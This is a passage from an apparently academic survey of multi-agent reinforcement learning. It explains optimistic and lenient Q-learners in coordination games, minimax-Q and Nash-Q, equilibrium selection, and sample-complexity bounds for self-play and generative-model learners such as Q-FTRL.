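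The joint entries stay valid when B changes its behaviour, so A only has to update its beliefs. But beliefs built from a full history change slowly. Suppose B has played $b_2$ for 1,000 rounds of the climbing game and then switches to $b_1$ for good. A should move from $a_2$ to $a_1$ once it thinks $b_1$ is more than five-sixths likely, which takes another 5,000 rounds with plain counts. Claus and Boutilier call this the main drawback of joint-action learners, and report that basing beliefs only on recent rounds helped considerably in initial experiments.

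Fulda and Ventura call the underlying problem action shadowing. An action that could lead to the best outcome looks worse than another because the learner's value for it mixes good and bad partner choices. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, use the closely related term relative overgeneralisation for cases where agents prefer a worse equilibrium because its actions do better against arbitrary partners. They note that this needs at least three actions per agent, and a short calculation rules it out with two. Suppose the good outcome gives a reward of $M$, the worse one $N$, and the two mismatches $x$ and $y$. Against random partners, agent A prefers its action from the worse outcome if $M+x<y+N$, and agent B does if $M+y<x+N$. Adding the two inequalities gives $M<N$, a contradiction, so at least one agent prefers its action from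 the good outcome.

The coordination game has a different problem, which Fulda and Ventura call equilibrium selection. Each agent can choose an action that is part of a best outcome, but the two actions may not be part of the same one. The penalty game has both problems, since the agents must first give up the safe action and then agree on a corner of the payoff table.

### Optimism with the joint table

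Since the joint-action learner's table shows which pairs are best, Claus and Boutilier changed the values used for exploration so that this information counted. They tried three rules:

- *Optimistic Boltzmann* values an action by its best entry, $\text{MaxQ}(a)=\max_b Q(a,b)$, as if B were sure to play the matching action.
- *Weighted optimistic Boltzmann* multiplies $\text{MaxQ}(a)$ by the probability, according to A's beliefs, that B plays the match.
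- *Combined* takes $\rho\,\text{MaxQ}(a)+(1-\rho)\,EV(a)$, with $\rho=0.5$ in the experiment.

In the penalty game with $k=-10$, suppose that A has learned the whole table and believes B will play $b_0$ with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.2 each. The rules then give these values:

| | Normal ($EV$) | Optimistic | Weighted | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | 4 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
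| $a_1$ | 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| $a_2$ | −4 | 10 | 2 | 3 |

Under the purely optimistic rule, A and B can't choose between their two corner actions, $a_0$ and $a_2$ in A's case, whatever they have seen each other do, so they keep miscoordinating and getting −10. The weighted and combined rules avoid the safe action and also use A's beliefs about B to choose between $a_0$ and $a_2$. At the start, when A thinks all three of B's actions are equally likely, the combined rule values A's actions at 5, 1.33 and 5. The normal rule values them at 0, 0.67 and 0, so it favours the safe action.

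The results matched this arithmetic. Normal exploration ended sometimes at 10 and sometimes at 2, and the optimistic rule did badly. The weighted and combined rules reached 10 every time, and the combined rule earned more along the way. Claus and Boutilier describe the experiments as preliminary and plot only this game, but it is the clearest evidence in their paper that seeing the partner's actions can help if the learner does more than average them.

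Fulda and Ventura's own algorithm, Incremental Policy Learning, also learns a joint table but doesn't model the partner. An agent starts with some probability on each action. Whenever its reward is at least as high as the largest entry in its joint table, it moves probability towards the action it has just played:

$$p(a)\leftarrow p(a)+\alpha\,(1-p(a))$$

In the penalty game, both agents get 10 at the same moment, so both move towards the same corner of the table. The algorithm is reported to learn a best outcome consistently when rewards are deterministic. In a one-state game like this, however, the largest entry in the table is roughly the highest reward the agent has received, and an agent can remember that reward without seeing anyone else's actions.

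### Optimism without it

An independent learner that gets −30 cannot tell whether its action was bad, its partner was exploring, or the game is noisy. Exploration by a partner becomes a more likely explanation as the team grows. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, point out that if each of $n$ agents explores with probability $\varepsilon$, at least one explores with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ this is 19 per cent for two agents and 88 per cent for twenty. Several algorithms therefore give less weight to low rewards, assuming that a partner caused them and will stop doing so.

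**Distributed Q-learning**, which Lauer and Riedmiller introduced in 2000, goes furthest. An agent raises an entry when it sees a better result and never lowers it:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\max\left\{Q(s,a),\;r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right\}$$

In the climbing game, A's three entries become 11, 7 and 6, and B's become 11, 7 and 5, so both choose their first action. To settle on the same equilibrium, each agent changes its policy only when its current action no longer has the highest value. If the agents in the penalty game first receive 10 at $(a_0,b_0)$, both adopt those actions immediately. When they later receive 10 at $(a_2,b_2)$, each agent's two actions are tied, so it keeps its current one.

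If rewards and transitions are deterministic, distributed Q-learning provably finds optimal policies in common-reward Markov games with any number of states. Fulda and Ventura write that in such games it has the same effect as joint-action learning but needs no extra information. However, an agent that never lowers a value will overestimate an action after a lucky reward. In a partly random version of the climbing game, $(a_1,b_1)$ gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 7. The agent's estimate stays at 14, so it prefers this reward to the reliable 11.

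**Hysteretic Q-learning** softens the rule by using two learning rates. Matignon and colleagues had proposed it in *Hysteretic Q-Learning*. With $\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ for the new estimate,

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\begin{cases}(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\delta & \text{if }\delta\ge Q(s,a)\\(1-\beta)\,Q(s,a)+\beta\,\delta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{with }\beta<\alpha$$

An entry settles where its increases, made at the larger rate $\alpha$, balance its decreases, made at the smaller rate $\beta$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.01$, A's values in the climbing game against a random B settle around 6.7, 3.3 and 5.4, so $a_0$ ranks first. Plain averaging gave −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, which ranked $a_2$ first. B's values settle around 6.7, 4.8 and 4.2, so its first action also moves to the top.

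With those rates, however, the gamble between 14 and 0 settles around 12.7, which is also above 11. Bringing it below 11 would require $\beta$ to be more than 27 per cent of $\alpha$. At that ratio, $a_0$ is worth only about 1.8 against a random partner and $a_2$ about 4.8, so $a_0$ again looks worse than $a_2$. No fixed ratio of $\beta$ to $\alpha$ handles both the penalties and the noise in this game while the partner is still choosing at random.

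**Lenient learning** changes the degree of optimism over time. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, give each action its own temperature, which falls slightly every time the agent plays that action. The agent always learns from a reward that is at least as high as its current value. It usually ignores a lower one while the action's temperature is high, and usually learns from it once the temperature is low. In Wei and Luke's later version, LMRL2, the probability of learning from a lower reward is

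$$1-e^{-1/(\theta\,T(a))}$$

where $\theta$ is a setting that controls how long lenience lasts. With $\theta=1$ and their starting temperature of 50, an agent takes 2 per cent of low rewards into account at first. After it has played the action about 780 times, the temperature is near 1 and the figure is 63 per cent. By then the partner has mostly settled, so a low reward is better evidence about the game itself.

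Wei and Luke ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each game, after tuning its settings for that game. The table shows how many runs ended at the best outcome. In the fully random climbing game, each cell has two equally likely rewards that average to the reward in the original game.

| Game | Plain Q-learning | Distributed | Hysteretic | Lenient (LMRL2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, $k=-10$ | 9,997 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,999 |
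| Climbing | 1,661 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,999 |
| Climbing, partly random | 1,820 | 2,821 | 7,454 | 9,930 |
| Climbing, fully random | 1,763 | 3,874 | 2,558 | 9,016 |

Matignon and colleagues ran 500 trials per game and got similar results where the two studies overlap. Plain Q-learning solved the ordinary climbing game in 16 per cent of trials, while distributed and hysteretic Q-learning solved it in all of them. In the partly random version, distributed Q-learning fell to 7 per cent and hysteretic Q-learning to 82 per cent. In the fully random version, hysteretic Q-learning never succeeded.

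Plain Q-learning does surprisingly well in the penalty game. Matignon and colleagues reached a best outcome with it in 97 per cent of trials even at $k=-100$, where the two good actions average −30 against a random partner. They credit a carefully chosen exploration schedule, and warn that changing one of its settings can turn success into failure. The averages against a random partner therefore describe the incentives at the start of learning, which a good schedule can sometimes overcome. In the climbing game, neither group found settings that got plain Q-learning to the best outcome in more than 17 per cent of trials.

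Tuning matters for the lenient learner too. Wei and Luke set $\theta$ to 10 million for the ordinary climbing game, 1,000 for the partly random one and 10 for the fully random one. The noisier the rewards, the sooner the agent has to stop ignoring low ones, so choosing $\theta$ well requires knowing roughly how noisy the game is. Matignon and colleagues left lenient learners out of their experiments because they found the original version too hard to tune.

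All of these algorithms also assume that low rewards come from the partner's temporary mistakes, which is most plausible when the partner runs the same algorithm. When Wei and Luke paired their lenient learner with a plain Q-learner in the ordinary climbing game, the pair reached the best outcome in 27 of 10,000 runs. With a hysteretic partner it did so in 7, and with a distributed Q-learning partner in 9,933. They did not retune the partners, so better settings might have helped, but the first two results are a very large drop from 9,999. The lenient learner does not observe its partner's actions, but its success here depended heavily on how its partner learned.

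### Hunters on a grid

In games with many states, a partner can share more than its current action, and Tan tried several forms of sharing in the hunting task. In one experiment, a scout that could not catch prey wandered at random and told a hunter what it saw. The hunter caught prey faster, and the further the scout could see, the more it helped. When two hunters scouted for each other but neither could see far, sharing made training worse, because neither could stay near the prey long enough for its partner to learn to follow. Pairs that could see further eventually caught prey faster than independent hunters.

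Tan also let hunters share a single policy, average their policies from time to time, or replay each other's successful hunts. In tasks that one hunter could manage alone, all of these made learning faster, but the hunters ended up no better than independent ones. Sharing what they sensed could give hunters a lasting advantage, both in these tasks and in joint tasks where it took two hunters to make a catch.

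*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* revisits the question with controls that the early experiments lacked. The researchers put two predators and two prey on a 5×5 or an 8×8 grid. A predator earned 100 for a capture and lost 5 per step, and a captured prey lost 100. They combined three speed conditions (equal, faster predators, faster prey) with unlimited or limited stamina, for six settings. Each team used either independent Q-learning (IQL) or central Q-learning (CQL), and the researchers ran all four pairings for 200,000 episodes with 10 random seeds each.

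CQL kept one table per team over the 25 joint actions of its two members and learned from the team's summed reward. Each member then valued each of its own actions by averaging the joint table over its partner's five actions with equal weight. This is Claus and Boutilier's rule with fixed, uniform beliefs about the partner, so it ignores anything the agent could have learned about its partner's habits.

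Central learning made both predators and prey perform worse on both grids. CQL did significantly worse in 22 of 24 comparisons on the small grid and in all 24 on the large one. CQL predators took up to 18.2 steps longer to capture prey, and CQL prey were caught up to 24.4 steps sooner. The summed reward caused part of this, because it makes it harder for an agent to learn what its own action contributed. At equal speed on the small grid, giving independent learners the team's reward added 3.3 steps to an episode, and replacing their separate tables with a joint one added another 4.3.

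Two trained predators counted as coordinating if they gained more from hunting together than each gained with a random partner, and also caught prey together or flanked them more often than random predators did. By this standard, CQL predators coordinated no more than IQL predators in any comparison. The only teams that coordinated were IQL predators in two settings on the small grid, and they no longer met the standard when the agents stopped making occasional random moves. Otherwise, predators mostly ganged up on a prey from the same side, which would also happen if each simply chased the nearest prey.

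The researchers also trained CQL predators that acted as a team, playing the best joint action in the table. On the small grid, with faster prey and unlimited stamina, this cut capture time by 42 per cent, from 40.8 steps to 23.7, and capture time fell in all 10 seeds. The learned table had the same form as before, so the gain came from how the predators used it. In the other small-grid settings, the change helped little or not at all. On the large grid, it increased capture time by 6 to 15 per cent in every setting.

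The likely reason is that the agents had too little experience on the large grid. It has 11.3 million states and the small grid about 280,000, but the agents had the same number of episodes on both. When the team looked up its best joint action, it had never tried that action in 14 to 27 per cent of cases on the small grid and 80 to 94 per cent on the large one. All values started at zero and most rewards were negative, so untried actions looked best, and a team on the large grid that played the "best" joint action was mostly trying something new.

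An important limit of the study is that one predator can capture prey alone. The researchers built a version that needs two predators, as Tan's joint tasks needed two hunters, but did not run it. The results show that a joint table can be a burden when teamwork is optional, but not how much it helps when teamwork is necessary.

They also found that a minor coding choice could change which method finished episodes sooner. Untried actions all have a value of zero, so a program needs a rule for breaking ties. In the usual implementation, IQL takes the first action in the list, which here was a move to the right, and CQL picks one at random. With these defaults on the large grid, episodes ended sooner when both teams used IQL than when both used CQL in five of the six settings. When both methods broke ties at random, CQL teams finished sooner in five of the six. This doesn't show that CQL's predators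 were better, because its prey were also bad at escaping, which shortens episodes. Predators that shared the first-in-the-list rule moved in step with each other more than predators that broke ties at random, but they didn't catch any more prey together.

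## Learning values for joint actions

Claus and Boutilier's joint tables hold only immediate rewards because a single-state game has no later states to account for. In a Markov game, entries also include future rewards, which single-agent Q-learning estimates from the best entry in the next state. In a joint table, the best entry may require a move that the other agent would never make, so a learner needs another way to value a state. The algorithms below differ mainly in how they do this.

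### One update, step by step

Suppose B is a jammer that gains exactly what A loses. In state $s$, A sends on channel 1 or channel 2 and B jams one of the two. A's estimates so far, including future rewards, are:

| | B jams 1 | B jams 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends on 1** | 0 | 6 |
| **A sends on 2** | 3 | 0 |

*Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) introduced the minimax-Q algorithm for games like this one. After each move, the algorithm does the following.

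1. **Record the joint action.** A sent on channel 1, B jammed channel 2, A received 3, and the game moved to state $s'$.
2. **Update one joint entry.** A already holds a value for $s'$, say 10. With $\gamma=0.9$ the new estimate is $3+0.9\times10=12$, and with $\alpha=0.5$ the entry 6 becomes 9. The other three entries stay as they are.
3. **Solve the one-state game.** A treats the four entries for $s$ as the payoffs of a one-shot game, called the stage game. If A sends on channel 1 with probability $p$, it expects $3(1-p)$ when B jams channel 1 and $9p$ when B jams channel 2. The lower of the two is as high as possible when they are equal, at $p=1/4$, where A gets 2.25 whatever B does.
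4. **Pass the value back.** A stores 2.25 as the value of $s$. The next time a move from any state leads into $s$, step 2 uses that number.

Before the update, A's best $p$ was $1/3$ and the value of $s$ was 2. Channel 1 has become more valuable, but A now uses it less because B has more reason to jam it. Ordinary Q-learning would have taken the maximum and set the value of $s$ to 9, as if B were certain to jam the wrong channel.

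A needs to see B's action in step 2 because otherwise it would know that it had sent on channel 1 but not whether to change the 0 or the 6.

### Four ways to value a state

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey*, fit most of the early algorithms into one template. Agent $i$ updates the entry for the joint action $a$ by

$$Q^i(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q^i(s,a)+\alpha\left[r^i+\gamma V^i(s')\right]$$

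and the algorithms differ in how they compute $V^i$.

| Method | Value of state $s$ | What it must observe besides the state |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | $\max_{\pi}\min_{b}\sum_{a}\pi(a)\,Q(s,a,b)$ | Both actions, own reward |
| Central Q-learning | $\max_{a}Q(s,a)$ over joint actions | All actions, the common reward |
| Nash-Q | Agent $i$'s payoff at a Nash equilibrium of the stage game | All actions, all rewards |
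| Joint-action learner | $\max_{a^i}\sum_{a^{-i}}\Pr(a^{-i})\,Q^i(s,(a^i,a^{-i}))$ | All actions, own reward |

Minimax-Q does not need the opponent's reward because the game is zero-sum. Central Q-learning treats the team as one decision-maker, so it maximises over joint actions and has no opponent to account for.

Nash-Q is for general-sum games, and each agent keeps a Q-table for every player. In the two-player version in Hu's (1998) *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information*, agent A updates both its tables after each move, using an equilibrium of the stage game that the two tables define. A therefore has to simulate agent B's learning as well as do its own. A's copy of B's table matches the one B keeps only if both agents start from the same values, use the same learning rates and pick the same equilibrium.

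*Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) treats minimax-Q and central Q-learning as special cases of Nash-Q, because both update towards the value of an equilibrium. The best joint action in a common-reward game is an equilibrium, since no agent can improve on it. Littman's Friend-or-Foe Q-learning builds on this idea, with an agent using the joint maximum with friends and the minimax value against foes. Both calculations need only the agent's own table, so it doesn't have to see other agents' rewards as it would in Nash-Q, but it must know in advance which agents are friends.

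### A test on the soccer field

Littman tested minimax-Q on a two-player soccer game played on a 4×5 grid. The players choose moves at the same time, and a player who tries to step onto the other's square loses the ball. An attacker who always makes the same move in the same situation can be blocked indefinitely, so a good attacker has to randomise.

Littman compared minimax-Q with Q-learning that kept no record of the opponent's action. He trained one learner of each type against a random player and one against a copy of itself, for a million steps each. Then he froze each policy and used Q-learning to train a new challenger to beat it. A perfect policy would win half its games against such a challenger. The minimax-Q policies won 35.0 and 37.5 per cent, so they had not fully converged, and the two Q-learning policies won none.

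In an easier test against a fixed hand-written player, the Q-learner trained against its copy won 76.3 per cent of its games, while the best minimax-Q policy won 53.7 per cent. Littman attributed this to luck, as the Q-learner had happened to learn a defence that was perfect against that particular player.

Littman's experiment is often the first evidence a reader sees for joint tables, but it changes two things at once. The Q-learners could not see the opponent's actions, and they could learn only deterministic policies. Littman blames their collapse mostly on the deterministic policies, so the result is stronger evidence for randomising against a worst-case opponent than for seeing the opponent's actions.

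### When the values converge

Littman recalls in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that he could not prove in 1994 that minimax-Q converges. He and Csaba Szepesvári published a proof in 1996 that covers every zero-sum Markov game. It requires the same conditions that single-agent Q-learning needs to converge, applied to joint actions instead of single ones.

The proof works because if no entry in a zero-sum game's payoff matrix changes by more than $\delta$, the game's value changes by no more than $\delta$. The discount factor then shrinks the error each time an update uses the next state's value. A maximum over joint actions has the same property, so the single-agent proof also applies to central Q-learning.

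The value of a Nash equilibrium can jump when a payoff changes slightly. For example, a stage game might have the payoffs of the radio game in which A and B are rivals, except that B's payoff at (low, low) is 4.99 instead of 4. One equilibrium is (low, high), which gives A 1. If B's payoff at (low, low) rises to 5.01, B prefers low power whatever A does, and the only equilibrium is (high, low), which gives A 5. A's value for the state can therefore rise from 1 to 5 although A's own payoffs have not changed.

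The convergence proof for Nash-Q avoids such jumps by restricting the games. Throughout learning, one of two conditions must hold, and the agents must always use the equilibrium it describes:

- every stage game has a *global optimum*, a joint action that gives every agent its highest payoff in the table; or
- every stage game has a *saddle point*, an equilibrium at which no agent is hurt if the others deviate.

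The radio game has neither, because A and B get their highest payoffs in different cells, and at each of the three equilibria at least one of them gets a lower payoff if the other changes its action.

Shoham and colleagues find these conditions very restrictive because they apply to every intermediate table, not just to the true game. It is hard to check in advance whether a game will meet them, and hard to think of natural examples beyond zero-sum and common-reward games, where simpler methods already work. It also took several papers to correct the first statement of the result.

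The convergence conditions for Nash Q-learning are sufficient but not necessary. In *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Hu and Wellman (2003) tested the algorithm on two small grid games whose stage games violated the conditions. It always converged in the first game, which has one equilibrium Q-function, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three. In both games, agents reached a jointly optimal path more often with Nash Q-learning than with single-agent Q-learning, and both agents did better even when only one of them used it.

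### Which equilibrium?

The second grid game points to a problem that more data doesn't solve. In the original radio game, A gets 5 at one equilibrium, (high, low), and B gets 5 at another, (low, high). Suppose A computes its update from the first equilibrium and B from the second. Each then values the state at 5, but they can't both get 5, because no cell in the table adds up to more than 8. Both use these values to update earlier states, so they learn to head for this state. When they get there, both use high power and receive nothing.

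The agents need some way to agree on an equilibrium. They could all run the same solver on the same tables and accept the first equilibrium it returns, but they would have agreed on this method before learning starts. Shoham and colleagues call such a device an "oracle", and ask why agents that can already coordinate by other means would use learning to do it. They also doubt that agents playing one long game should compute an equilibrium of each stage game.

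Correlated Q-learning, by Amy Greenwald and colleagues, replaces the Nash equilibrium with a correlated equilibrium, which a linear program can find. A game can have many correlated equilibria, so the method still needs a rule for choosing among them. It also assumes that the agents will have a shared signal when they play, which Shoham and colleagues see no reason to expect.

The problem does not arise in zero-sum games, because all equilibria have the same value. Common-reward games have a mild form of it. The agents agree on the value of a state, but two joint actions may tie for best, as in the penalty game, and a single controller can pick either. In a general-sum game a controller can make sure that A and B use the same equilibrium, but it still has to decide which of them gets the 5. Littman later concluded that "it's not really clear that the general sum setting can be meaningfully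 solved".

### How many episodes self-play needs

All these proofs concern what happens after unlimited experience. Bab and Brafman (2008), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games*, complained that convergence results give no clue to how the algorithms perform in practice, and ran experiments to find out. Theorists have since put numbers on the amount of experience, mostly for two-player zero-sum games in self-play with both players' actions visible. (Some earlier bounds assumed a generative model, which makes exploration unnecessary.)

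In the bounds, $S$ is the number of states, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of actions the two players have, and $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy. Rewards are between 0 and 1 per step. A pair of policies is good enough if the sum of each player's gain from switching to a best response to the other's policy is at most $\varepsilon$.

**Value iteration** learns a model of the game. Shapley showed in 1953 how to solve a known zero-sum Markov game by working backwards, solving one stage game per state. When the transitions are unknown, the learner counts how often each state and joint action has led to each next state, and plans with the estimated probabilities. It adds a bonus to the values of rarely tried joint actions so that the players try them, plays one episode, updates the counts and plans again. VI-ULCB, an algorithm of this kind, needs on the order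 of $H^4S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The factor $S^2AB$ equals the number of transition probabilities to estimate at each step, since each of the $SAB$ combinations of state and joint action has $S$ possible next states.

**Nash Q-learning** learns values without estimating a model of the environment. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, proved that an optimistic version needs on the order of $H^5SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, one factor of $S$ fewer than value iteration. They attribute the difference to Q-learning using each sample in only one update, with a next-state value that does not depend on that sample. Value iteration reuses its samples, so its errors are harder to control.

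Their algorithm keeps two tables, an upper and a lower estimate of each joint value. It adds a bonus to the upper table and subtracts it from the lower one, and the bonus for the $t$-th visit to a joint action shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$. The player who wants a high total uses the upper table and its opponent uses the lower one, so each is optimistic about its own prospects. But the two tables no longer describe a zero-sum game. Finding a Nash equilibrium for such a pair is PPAD-complete, so the algorithm instead computes a coarse correlated equilibrium by linear programming, in polynomial time, and draws both players' actions from it together. Bai and colleagues list the running time of VI-ULCB as PPAD-complete.

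After enough episodes, the two estimates are close on average and the value of the game lies between them. Neither player has a safe policy yet, because a policy that earned the right amount during training may still lose badly to an opponent that has studied it. Bai and colleagues therefore build the final policy from the training history. A player picks a past episode at random and plays the policy stored from it. After every step, it looks up earlier visits to the same state and joint action, picks one at random with more weight on recent ones, and continues with the policy from that episode. This requires the player to store its policies from every episode and to see its opponent's actions even after learning has ended.

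*A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) then showed that value iteration does not need the extra factor of $S$. Its algorithm, Nash-VI, also returns one ordinary policy per player instead of a mixture of old ones. The last column below shows the part of each bound that depends on states and actions, for 100 states and five actions per player.

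| | Episodes, up to constants and logarithms | States and actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration (VI-ULCB) | $H^4S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ | 250,000 |
| Nash Q-learning | $H^5SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | 2,500 |
| Later value iteration (Nash-VI) | $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | 2,500 |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ | 1,000 |

The first three are worst-case guarantees with unknown constants, so they show how the need for data grows, not how many episodes a given game will take. The remaining gap between Nash-VI and the lower bound is the difference between $AB$ and $A+B$. V-learning closes this gap, but with a higher power of $H$.

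### Growth with the number of agents

With two players, the product $AB$ is a nuisance. With more, it takes over. Liu, Yu and colleagues extended their analysis to general-sum games with any number of players, and the bound became $H^4S^2\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$, where the product runs over every player's number of actions. If each agent has five actions:

| Agents | Joint actions per state | Entries per state if each agent tracks only its own |
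|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 10 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 25 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 50 |
| 20 | about 95 trillion | 100 |

If each agent has five actions, a simulator that runs a million joint actions a second could try all of them for ten agents in a given state in about ten seconds. For twenty agents it would need three years, and longer if outcomes are random, because each joint action would need more than one try. Nash-Q also multiplies the storage, since each of ten agents keeps ten Q-tables, one for every agent.

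Solving the stage game also takes more computation as the number of joint actions grows. Even with two soccer players and 25 joint actions, minimax-Q solves a linear program after every move, a million times per training run, which Littman called somewhat problematic. If players take turns, a maximum of minimums can replace the linear program. Tian and colleagues call equilibrium-finding the computational bottleneck of the earlier online algorithms for two-player games. With ten agents that have five actions each, the linear program for a coarse correlated equilibrium has 9,765,625 unknowns, one for each joint action.

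A neural network can replace the table and estimate the values of untried joint actions from those of similar ones. *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation* (2025) builds on Nash Q-learning in this way for simulated attacks on computer networks. Nash Q-learning alternates between computing an equilibrium and using it to update the Q-values, and the neural network speeds up only the update.

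## What a simulator gives a centralised learner

Minimax-Q and the algorithms that followed it need a record of every agent's actions. During training, that record usually comes from a simulator, a software environment in which the designer runs all the agents. For the two transmitters, the simulator could be a short program that takes a state and two power levels and returns two rewards and the next state. The designer's code picks both power levels, so the learner can know both.

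### Five things it can supply

A log of actions is only part of what a simulator can supply, and algorithms differ in what they need.

| What the simulator supplies | What a learner can do with it | Which methods need it |
|---|---|---|
| A log of every agent's actions, and often rewards | Update single entries of a joint table | Minimax-Q, central Q-learning, Nash-Q, joint-action learners |
| The hidden state | Learn from facts that the agents' own sensors miss | Teacher-student training, critics that see the full state |
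| Control of every policy | Rule out misleading opponents and choose what to explore | Nash-VI and other self-play methods |
| Resets | Start episodes in rare or difficult states | Methods that practise from chosen starting points |
| A sample for any state and joint action | Estimate any entry without reaching it in play | Model-based learning and Q-FTRL, both described below |

A simulator may supply only some of these. A commercial video game might log every player's moves but have no way to load an arbitrary position, which rules out the last row.

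*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes several levels of reset access for a single agent. In ordinary online learning, every episode begins wherever the environment puts the agent. With a local simulator, the agent can return to states it has already visited. It may also be able to start from a distribution of states chosen to cover the environment well. If a traffic jam occurs in one episode out of 10,000, a learner that can start in the jam experiences it in a single episode instead of waiting about 10,000.

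Whoever builds a simulator also decides the number of agents and whether they compete or cooperate. Daskalakis and colleagues say that centralised algorithms are typically used where both are known beforehand.

### The generative model

A simulator that can do what the last row of the table describes is called a generative model. The learner names a state $s$, a joint action $a$ and a step $h$, and gets back a next state drawn from the true probabilities:

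$$s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)$$

A centralised learner with a simulator can query states that sensible play would never reach, and it can repeat the same query many times. This removes the problem of exploration, so theorists can study how much data a game requires without also working out how to reach each state.

The obvious way to use a simulator is to estimate the whole game and then solve the estimate. *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zhang, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) analyses how well this works in two-player zero-sum games. The learner calls the simulator $N$ times for every state and joint action, and estimates the probability of moving to each next state as the share of those calls that returned it. It then solves the estimated game with a planner such as Shapley's value iteration.

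The estimation step works for any Markov game. The radio band with a clear and a congested state has eight combinations of state and joint action, so sampling each one 1,000 times takes 8,000 simulator calls. If both transmitters use low power in the clear state, about 100 of the 1,000 calls will lead to congestion, so the estimated probability of congestion is 0.1, give or take 0.01. An independent learner could not learn this probability from any amount of its own experience.

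For games with a discount factor $\gamma$, the total number of samples needed to estimate the value of the game to within $\varepsilon$ is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{SAB}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the value of a state can be as high as 10. Keeping the error to at most 1 then takes on the order of 1,000 simulator calls per combination.

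Finding good policies is harder, because a tiny change in the estimated values can make a planner return a very different policy. For an arbitrary planner, the number of samples needed for the guarantee grows with the fifth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of the third, which is 100 times as many samples at $\gamma=0.9$. The third power is enough if the planner's policies change only slightly when the values change slightly. One way to build such a planner is to give each player a small bonus for randomising, so that every stage game has a single solution.

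The estimated transition table does not depend on the rewards, so a designer can change the reward function and plan again without collecting new data. Covering $M$ reward functions multiplies the bound only by $\log M$. But Zhang and colleagues proved that if the rewards are unavailable during sampling, any algorithm needs a number of samples that grows with the product $AB$, because the decisive reward could belong to a joint action it sampled too little. If the rewards are available during sampling, their lower bound grows only with $A+B$. With 100 actions per player, these factors are 10,000 and 200, a gap that does not arise in single-agent problems.

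### From the product to the sum

Li, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*, closed the gap for known rewards with an algorithm called Q-FTRL. It starts at the last step of the episode and finishes each step before moving to the one before it. At each step, it runs $K$ rounds, and in every round it does the following for each agent $i$:

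1. **Sample.** For every state $s$ and each of agent $i$'s own actions $a^i$, the simulator draws the other agents' actions from their current policies and returns one reward and one next state.
2. **Update.** Agent $i$ moves its estimate $Q^i(s,a^i)$ towards the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, as in Q-learning.
3. **Adjust the policy.** Agent $i$ sets the probability of each action in proportion to $e^{\eta Q^i(s,a^i)}$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate, so actions with high estimates become more likely.

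The algorithm returns a weighted mixture of the policies from all rounds. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player can average its own policies separately.

Two transmitters need four calls per state in each round, the same as the number of joint actions, but twenty transmitters need 40 calls instead of 1,048,576. The saving comes from never filling in the joint table. Agent A estimates the averages in its induced decision problem using B's current policy, so it makes few calls for actions B rarely takes. Spreading the samples evenly is good enough for a single agent, but Li and colleagues point out that with several agents the sampling has to follow the policies as they change.

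Q-FTRL has features of both centralised and independent learning. No agent needs to see another's action, and Li and colleagues call the procedure decentralised apart from the final mixing of policies. But it depends on the simulator more heavily than minimax-Q does. Training requires placing the game in state $s$ on request, holding the other agents' policies fixed for the round and sampling their actions from those policies, none of which a transmitter in the field can do.

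The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, November 2026) compares the bounds for games with $H$ steps and any number of agents. The last column gives the action-dependent factor for ten agents with five actions each.

| | Samples, up to constants and logarithms | What it finds | Action factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the game, then plan | $H^4S\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | Nash equilibrium or CCE | 9,765,625 |
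| Q-FTRL | $H^4S\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | Nash equilibrium if two-player zero-sum, otherwise CCE | 50 |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | $H^4S\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | | 5 |

Q-FTRL is therefore optimal when the number of agents is fixed. Chen and colleagues conjecture that some algorithm can reach the lower bound, but nobody has found one yet. V-learning's bound already depends on the size of only the largest action set, but it has two extra powers of $H$. For general-sum games, the first row counts only samples and not computation, because finding a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game may be intractable.

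*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) uses a generative model to find Nash equilibria in a class of general-sum games called potential games, where a single function tracks what each agent gains by changing its own policy. Its sample bound grows with $1/\varepsilon^4$, so making the error $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller multiplies the bound by 10,000, compared with 100 for the methods in the table.

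### Go, StarCraft and a warehouse

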